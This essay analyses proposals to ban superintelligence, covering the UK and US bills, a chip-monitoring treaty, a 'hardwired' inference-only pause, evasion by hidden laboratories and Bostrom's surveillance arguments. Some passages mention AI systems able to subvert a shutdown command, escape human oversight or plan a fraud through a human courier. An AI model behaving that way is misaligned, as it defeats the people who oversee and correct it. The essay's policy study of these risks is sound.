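ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK Parliament, has a more exact test of whether an AI system has an ability "independently". It does if it can use the ability while the people involved play only a nominal part, merely supply resources and carry out its directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. For example, an AI system that plans a fraud and tells a hired courier where to collect the money still counts as acting independently, because the courier only follows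 its directions.

The weak point is the word "nominal". In the example of an AI agent that takes 20,000 actions overnight, an employee who spent one second on each action could approve them all in under six hours. The company could then show that a human had approved every action, and a court would have to decide whether that was control. A rule about autonomy also does little to stop a person from deliberately using a capable tool to do harm, since that person really is in control. Users can also make a model more autonomous after a regulator has approved it.

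### The American bill

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, announced the US bill on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

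*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" extends the definition to AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that a model such as Astra already qualifies. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports a later definition based on superiority to humans "in most domains", and The Standard describes the House bill in similar terms. This narrower definition would probably leave more of today's models legal, though regulators would still have to decide what counts as a domain.

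Both versions have an alternative test that does not compare AI with people. AI that could disempower humanity would count as superintelligence even if it was poor at everything else. So a system that could only attack power grids and military networks might be banned if it did that well enough.

The bill combines its permanent ban with a temporary pause based on training compute. The Standard reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below the threshold, while the largest Llama 3.1 is above it. Taken literally, the pause would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix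 a fault. According to the sponsors' summary, however, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the sentences could apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting without a company. Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company.

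Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and has little chance of passing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) cites the Republican majority in Congress and President Trump's resistance to more oversight. One of Trump's executive orders rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, which is close to the opposite of what the bill requires. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January. The same article contrasts his permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve.

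### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft would ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same wording from the bill as introduced.

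This avoids the problem of the human level, because it doesn't matter how the system compares with a person. But the only conclusive proof that a system can defeat the police and the army would be that it had done so. ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates what it calls precursors. It names four skills that a system could exercise independently: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. Anyone who does work designed to materially improve one of these skills commits an offence. An improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase.

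The draft would therefore limit further progress in particular skills, even in systems far from superintelligence. It would probably also limit general programming ability, because that helps a model break into computers. Ministers would have to make rules about abilities that transfer in this way. Some of the definitions are very broad. High-risk technology includes "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, so on a literal reading an AI that could design a delivery van on its own would have a precursor skill. An AI that runs a successful online shop could meet the definition of being able to earn enough revenue to buy services.

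The draft also bans automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the aims or methods of the work without a person's approval before each important stage. This could soon affect existing companies, since some already say that AI writes a substantial fraction of their code, but they could comply by having an engineer approve each important stage. The draft also requires the Home Secretary to designate compute as a resource to monitor, and the suppliers that ministers select would have to record who uses it and for what. But the draft sets no threshold in FLOP like the American one.

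The draft sets a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for developing or operating a superintelligence and for intentional work on automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the model and related equipment destroyed unless investigators needed them as evidence. Good intentions would be no defence to a charge of deliberately developing a superintelligence.

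The British government does not support the bill, and bills from individual members rarely become law without its support. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

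Sobel has also argued for an amendment that would give the government an AI "kill switch". Its definition of superintelligence, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is narrower than the definition in his bill, because a system must be able to do all three to qualify. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has rejected the idea of a kill switch, and that the Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described that debate as upcoming, which suggests that MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th.

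## Checking and enforcing the limit

A national ban binds only the companies that one government can regulate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others continued, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement they proposed in November 2025 therefore has to cover the whole world and work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, and each would also gather its own evidence about the other.

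### Finding the chips

The coalition would start by finding the AI chips that already exist. Police and intelligence agencies would look for them through sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use and tip-offs from insiders. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site at short notice.

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the total they make up. If a government hides 10,000 chips, they can do the same work whether the rest of the world has one million or a hundred million. Tracking only new chips would therefore not be enough, although it would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. The MIRI team would not rely on owners to declare their chips either, because each superpower would assume that the other was holding some back.

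This step relies on chips leaving traces. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will report it to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. A military laboratory has no such reason to report its purchases. Electricity use reveals the largest sites, whoever owns them. With cooling, 100,000 AI chips draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Sixteen chips draw only about as much as three home chargers for electric cars, too little to be identified from a power bill.

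New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that some manufacturing steps have only one supplier in the world. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check that it arrived at a registered data centre. This relies on the governments of the few countries that host those suppliers, and on customs officers who can stop smuggling.

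### The sixteen-chip rule

The agreement would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing power as one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would not affect home computers but would cover many university computing centres.

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, sixteen chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP, where the agreement starts to require approval, in about 18 days. Reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. The rule therefore makes it very slow to reach the ban in secret, but it does not stop people from secretly passing the lower threshold.

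A group could speed this up by combining several legal clusters. Eighteen clusters of 16 chips, linked over the internet, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, or longer in practice because internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. The chips would cost about $9 million. To catch the group, inspectors would have to discover that 18 apparently separate owners were working together.

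*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post by the researchers who wrote *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), discusses whether every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce the rules. The 16-chip rule in the MIRI team's agreement puts that point between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how long a cheater will wait and how many clusters it can combine.

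### Telling training from inference

Inspectors at a monitored facility have to find out what the chips are doing. During inference, a chip reads the model's parameters and calculates an answer. During training, it also works out how each parameter should change and writes the new values back, and thousands of chips keep exchanging these changes. Training therefore causes much heavier traffic across a data centre, which inspectors could measure. The MIRI team expects inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring, so fewer inspections would be needed.

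*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two technical checks. In sampled recomputation, an inspector picks some of the answers that a data centre claims to have produced, runs the same questions through the declared model and compares the results. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a calculation as stated, without revealing the data.

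Random sampling is a good way to detect false entries in a data centre's log. Suppose an operator uses 6 per cent of the data centre for secret training and hides this by inventing 6 per cent of the log entries. If an inspector checks 100 entries at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about one in 500. However, sampling only tests the work that the operator has declared. If the operator leaves the secret training out of the log, inspectors have to notice that the chips are doing more work than the log accounts for.

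The MIRI team's ban also needs checks that are almost continuous and much more accurate than a slowdown would require. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log how they use every hour of chip time, and argues that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if the companies tried to deceive them. That would be accurate enough for the slowdown it proposes, in which, for example, a company cuts the share of its computation that goes to making models more capable from 66 per cent to 20. But 6 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days.

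Forbidding all training is simpler than permitting some of it. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computation for inference. Lui notes that checking whether a training run obeys a limit is probably harder than checking that no training is happening, but a limit would let some useful training continue. She warns against relying mostly on the simpler method. The MIRI team's agreement needs both kinds of check, because it permits training below 10²⁴ FLOP.

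Even monitoring that works does little good unless both sides trust it. Without that trust, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), states could show each other everything their chips are running, but this would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. That would be easy to check, but people would lose the benefits of the models they already use.

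### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues want the agreement's ban on research into better algorithms to be narrow, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. The ban would also cover research that could defeat the agreement's checks.

Research is harder to police than chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and send it by email. The MIRI team argues that only a few thousand people, or at most tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary intelligence work. The team also proposes that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs, they would know that somebody had done forbidden research.

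This check works only where there are inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that reviewing the runs on monitored chips cannot rule out a secret data centre developing and using new methods. It also raises the problem of AI systems that can do the research themselves. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using a permitted model for forbidden work. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so they could be confident of this only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

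The objection is therefore largely correct. Interviews would deter people with careers to lose and make it hard for a company to employ hundreds of researchers on a banned project, but they would not stop a small group protected by a government. The research ban can slow the spread of better methods, but it cannot give either superpower as much confidence as a chip count can.

### Export controls and force

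Some countries would stay outside the agreement, and the coalition would try to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment away from them. Such controls can work. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who expects its major releases to slip from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas computing. Analysts told Lin that chips from the Chinese company Huawei may fill part of the gap by 2027.

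This shows that export controls can delay a developer, but also that the United States is now using them against the country it would need as a partner. American policy has been unsteady too. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule on which countries could buy advanced AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and then failed to deliver a replacement. An agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on controls that change with each administration.

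If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Scher and colleagues say members could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project, which they compare to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. They do not list the means, but such interventions have included sabotage and air strikes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

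This threat is credible against a small country but not against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. If one of them broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions but would mainly respond by resuming its own AI development. Enforcement between the two countries therefore depends on each being able to detect a violation while restarting is still worthwhile.

### The hardwired pause

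In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause. It would gradually eliminate chips that could train a dangerous model, whereas the MIRI team's agreement would keep those chips and have inspectors monitor them. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the pause would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years.

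Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training requires. Chipmakers could also set these up to run only models that had passed safety standards. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones arrived. The economist Barry Eichengreen, with Fithian and Holliday, adds in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

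A manufacturer can make an inference-only chip by building the parameters of a single approved model into its circuits. The chip cannot store new values, so it cannot train. Such chips already exist, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that one of them, the Taalas HC1, has ten times the performance of the graphics processors that most AI companies use. Few buyers now want a chip whose model will be outdated within a year. If nobody could train a better model for a decade, the chip would stay useful for much longer.

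The plan assumes that the supply of chips is easier to control than their use. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes these machines, and it gets their mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. *We need a hardware moratorium now* contrasts the plan with the MIRI team's approach, arguing that data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not.

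The working paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has done so. Fithian told Nautilus that if either superpower refused, the rest of the supply chain could slow it down a lot, but stopping it would be much harder. China has come closest to producing the whole chain domestically, though it still needs some components from abroad.

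Fithian acknowledges that inference-only chips would take time to produce and that somebody would have to govern the existing chips in the meantime. For the first few years, then, the hardwired pause needs much the same census and inspectors as the MIRI team's agreement. Fithian also says the tools for verification are still in development.

### How the two designs compare

The two designs could tolerate very different amounts of cheating. Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that he and his co-authors on the working paper found that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips. If the world had 20 million chips, a round number chosen for illustration, the remainder would be fewer than 20,000.

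The table shows how long hidden chips would need to complete each of three training runs. The last column uses Fithian's estimate that GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. It assumes that the run used 100,000 chips for five months and that the hidden chips are of the same type. The other columns assume H100s running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

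| Hidden chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one legal cluster) | 18 days | 5 years | 2,600 years |
| 288 (18 legal clusters) | 1 day | 100 days | 145 years |
| 6,000 (6% of a large data centre) | 70 minutes | 5 days | 7 years |
| 20,000 (0.1% of 20 million) | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 2 years |

If a single government held all 20,000 missing chips, it could break the MIRI team's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days, but it would need two years just to repeat the training of a model OpenAI has already released. A census that finds 99.9 per cent of chips is therefore probably good enough for the hardwired pause but far from good enough for the MIRI team's ban. The ban's lower limit offers a bigger margin of safety only if inspectors can enforce it.

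The hardwired pause achieves this tolerance by having a more limited goal. It would stop new models from going beyond the frontier, but the most capable existing models could run on a very large scale if regulators approved them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, controls on training become less relevant and governments have to control inference. Safety would then depend on which models the regulators approved. A mistake would also be hard to correct, because developers cannot retrain a model to remove a fault if its parameters are part of the circuits. Owners would have to remove the chips.

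The hardwired pause has a clear advantage if the agreement collapses, because inference-only chips would make a sudden restart much slower. A country that kept its training-capable chips could leave the MIRI team's agreement and start a large run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues concede this, and say that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries decommissioned the chips and the factories. Their agreement lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using AI. Inference-only chips would preserve most of that use, but they would delay a restart by less than a decade if chip factories kept running and could switch back to training-capable designs.

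Replacing the hardware is expensive. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, at about $31,000 each, contains more than $3 billion of chips. A slow phase-out would waste only part of that, since companies replace their chips every few years anyway. Specialised chips could also make inference cheaper. Krueger says the plan would not wreck the American economy, but he is defending his own proposal. Mint also warns that the owners of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. The MIRI team's agreement wastes less hardware, but it restricts far more training and puts inspectors inside every large data centre, where they might learn trade secrets.

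Both plans also fail to prevent someone from training a new model on an approved model's answers, which would let each training run on hidden chips achieve more.

### A hidden laboratory

The most common objection to a ban is that honest developers would stop while a hidden laboratory continued and took the lead. Fithian replies that cheating on the necessary scale would be very difficult. According to the article in Mint, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were for something else. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. A Chinese project of that size would therefore take a large part of the country's chips away from visible work.

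A hidden laboratory would also lose the chance to learn from leading developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that a slower United States would keep its lead more easily than many people think. These estimates are for developers who compete openly. A secret laboratory would be further handicapped because it could not recruit publicly or buy many new chips without attracting attention.

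These replies are strong for the first year or two of a ban and weaker after that. The laboratory with 20,000 chips needs two years to match Astra's training run, but a ten-year pause gives it ten, and it doesn't have to hurry if nobody else is advancing. The hardwired pause partly addresses this, because hidden chips wear out and their owner would struggle to replace them. The owner could still get more out of the surviving chips by improving its algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders may one day have to choose between staying in the agreement, at the risk that a secret project succeeds, and taking the risk of leaving it to build superintelligence themselves.

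But without a ban, several companies would openly do the same work as the hidden laboratory, and do it faster because they would have many times as many chips. The hidden laboratory would be more dangerous than those companies only if it were much more reckless, or if its owner would use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Both are possible, and they are good reasons not to accept a ban without inspections, but they are weaker reasons to reject one that includes inspections, since these make a secret project smaller and slower.

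### Surveillance and authoritarian power

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, makes the more fundamental objection that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. Such a tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a ban might exchange one existential risk for another.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They would reduce the risk of abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, publishing what the inspectors do and putting the inspectors under the control of several countries. They also point out that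 the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

Those precedents show that such powers are feasible, but not that they are safe. The comparison with a private superintelligence is a stronger argument, but it works only if the agreement prevents one. If the agreement failed, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

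The danger also varies a good deal between parts of the agreement. An inspector who counts chips deals with organisations that own at least half a million dollars' worth of specialised hardware, and learns little about private citizens. The research ban is more worrying, because officials would have to watch thousands of individuals and decide which ideas they may discuss. An authoritarian government could use the agreement as an excuse to arrest a dissident by calling his work AI research.

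The hardwired pause would probably need less surveillance of this kind, since an idea for a better training method is less useful to people who have no chips to train with. Its main political danger is the list of approved models. If every new AI chip ran only those models, whoever controlled the list could decide what the models would refuse to discuss, and a government could use that power to censor its citizens. A narrow safety test with a right of appeal would reduce the risk, but only in countries whose courts can overrule the government.

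## Keeping the limit in force for decades

Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. They concede that new methods of AI development could weaken the agreement. Inspectors would be enforcing a fixed limit on the number of operations while people learned to do more with each one. Over thirty years, the agreement would also have to survive seven or eight American presidential terms, and any new president might want to leave it.

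### Better algorithms

Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. A training run at the MIRI team's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP will eventually produce a model as capable as a run at the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP produces today. The thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so if efficiency improves r-fold each year, this takes ln 100 ÷ ln r years. That is 4.2 years at 3× a year, 2.6 at 6× and 1.1 at 60×.

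Researchers have proposed all three rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or nearly 3× a year. It measured how well a model predicts text, which misses much of what developers add after the main training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put scores from many tests on one scale and found a faster rate, roughly 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI team's agreement, suggested the highest rate, based on how little computation newer models needed to match older models' scores.

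Catching up matters most for a ceiling, because a developer who wants to evade it can copy what others have done. But Scher's estimate is tentative, and part of the catching up probably comes from small models trained on the answers of large ones. A halt would stop the supply of new large models, though the old ones would remain.

Other evidence suggests that even 3× could be too fast for small runs, and 10²² FLOP is small by current standards. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute most of the gain since 2012 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation, so they conclude that small models have improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply.

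A research ban would slow all of these rates, but nobody has measured by how much. The table shows how long the factor of 100 would take if the ban had no effect, made each improvement take twice as long, or made each take ten times as long.

| Efficiency gain per year without a ban | Ban has no effect | Ban halves the pace | Ban cuts the pace by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
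| 6× | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 26 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |

To keep the thresholds meaningful for 20 years, governments would have to hold the improvement to about 26 per cent a year. That means cutting the pace by 79 per cent if the natural rate is 3× a year, and by 94 per cent if it is 60×. Research effort would have to fall by even more than the pace, because a smaller group of researchers duplicates less work. If the pace rises with the square root of research effort, removing 90 per cent of the effort cuts the pace by only 68 per cent, and cutting the pace by 90 per cent requires removing 99 per cent of the effort.

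A ban would also stop researchers from testing their ideas in very large training runs, an advantage this calculation leaves out. If the biggest improvements show their value only at scale, as the transformer did, a small secret group might not recognise one. However, AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, and a ban on hiring would not affect them. A ban could plausibly halve the pace of progress, but there is no good evidence that it could achieve the 90 per cent cut that a limit lasting decades would need for most of these rates.

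The agreement allows negotiators to respond by lowering the thresholds. If they didn't, an owner of the 16 unmonitored chips it permits could eventually train in 18 days a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, a run at the lower threshold would match Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in a little under ten years. At 6× a year, it would take six. But each reduction would bring more laboratories, universities and small companies under inspection, and the coalition would need their governments to agree every time.

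### The race between two states

Suppose the American and Chinese governments would both rather halt together than race, but each fears that if it halts alone, the other could build a superintelligence and dominate it. The table shows each government's score for each outcome, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with the American score first.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
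| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by halting if China halts, since 3 is more than 2, and by racing if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side's choice depends on how sure it is that the other will halt. If the American government thinks China will halt with probability p, halting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so halting is better only when p is more than a half. Two governments that both want a halt will therefore race if each is only 40 per cent sure that the other will halt.

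With verification, inspectors may catch a cheat early enough for the honest side to restart its own programme. Both countries then race and score 1, instead of the cheat scoring 2 and the honest side 0. If d is the chance of catching a cheat in time, halting is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the rival halts, is more than (1 − d) ÷ 2. If inspectors would catch four cheats out of five in time, a government needs to be only a little more than 10 per cent confident that its rival will halt.

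The temptation to cheat could be much greater than this. If racing alone scored 4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise alone would not prevent this, but inspections could still make a halt stable. Cheating an honest partner would score 4 if it succeeded and 1 if inspectors caught it, which averages less than the 3 for keeping to the halt if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. If a government valued sole possession of superintelligence at 30, they would have to catch at least 93 per cent. How reliable a treaty's inspections must be therefore depends on how much its members think they could gain by cheating.

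This depends on what they believe about alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that whoever builds a superintelligence dies along with everyone else, a country would gain nothing by racing while others stop, and would lose nothing it could have kept by stopping while others race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that safe superintelligence is possible. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which makes stopping alone the worst outcome. Convincing governments that nobody could control a superintelligence would therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

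Information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled teams that could each move faster by taking fewer precautions, and found that the danger rose when the teams knew more about each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. An inspector should therefore be able to report that a country is complying without revealing how quickly it could build a superintelligence if it left the agreement.

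To last for decades, a treaty also has to survive every change of government. If two superpowers each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would still be members after 30 years would be 0.98⁶⁰, about 30 per cent. Good inspections reduce the incentive to break the treaty in secret, but they do little to stop a government that changes its mind and leaves openly.

### Bostrom's two theses

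The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, a ban on superintelligence alone would only delay it. Chemists, neuroscientists and chip designers would go on making discoveries for their own reasons, some of which would make superintelligence easier to build.

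The conjecture is hard to test because it includes no date. If people haven't built something after a century, a defender can say that they will build it in the next one. The conjecture also leaves out the order in which technologies arrive, which may matter more. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of missile defence. An effective shield against nuclear missiles would have very different effects depending on whether countries developed it before or after they had large numbers of missiles. Similarly, a limit that only delays superintelligence could still be worth having if alignment research finishes first.

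Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns what happens if discoveries continue. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a few household materials. Physicists could not rule this out before they understood fission, and people were lucky that a bomb requires uranium or plutonium that only states can easily produce.

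Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to solve their worst coordination problems, such as arms races. People's motives also vary so much that some would use a civilisation-destroying technology even though it would destroy them too.

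To be stable, such a world might need policing that could intercept almost anyone before they acted, and global governance that could stop any state. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear round the neck at all times. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He warns that this system could help a tyrant and doesn't recommend building it, but he claims that the alternatives might be worse if the urn contains a black ball of the household kind.

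Nielsen calls such a ball a "recipe for ruin" and expects people to find one eventually under existing institutions. But he says a recipe is dangerous only in some circumstances. For example, a deadly virus does little harm to people who are already immune to it. So in most cases people might be able to defend themselves in advance without universal surveillance, although Nielsen accepts that suppression may be the only protection against a few possible recipes.

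The economist Bryan Caplan made a more political objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before Bostrom proposed the hypothesis. Past tyrannies have had foreign rivals, which showed their subjects that life could be better and sometimes defeated them in war. A world government would have no such rivals, so if it became tyrannical, it might last far longer than the Soviet Union did. Bostrom's two remedies are therefore most dangerous together, because the policing would suppress opposition at home and the global governance would leave no rivals abroad.

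A ceiling on AI can be enforced today without freedom tags, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that inspectors can find. Better algorithms could change this. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year for ten years, a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could do in about 12 hours. Preventing such runs would mean monitoring individual chips in private hands, which is close to the policing that Bostrom describes. The longer algorithms keep improving, the more surveillance it would take to keep the limit from weakening.

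### Technologies that people have held back

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or cancer. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. American officials relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

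The pause is a good precedent for stopping quickly, but it lasted about seven months. It was also easier than an AI pause would be. The researchers were a small community that largely depended on government grants, and the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. They could also test the danger in small, contained experiments, whereas a superintelligence that escaped during a test might prevent any further tests.

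The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, because it restricts something with military value. It came into force in 1975 and bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

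Joy cited America's renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent for giving up dangerous technologies. The Soviet programme shows what can happen when d in the race game is close to zero. But biological weapons are easier to hide than AI training, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, and a factory needs no scarce component that only one company in the world can supply.

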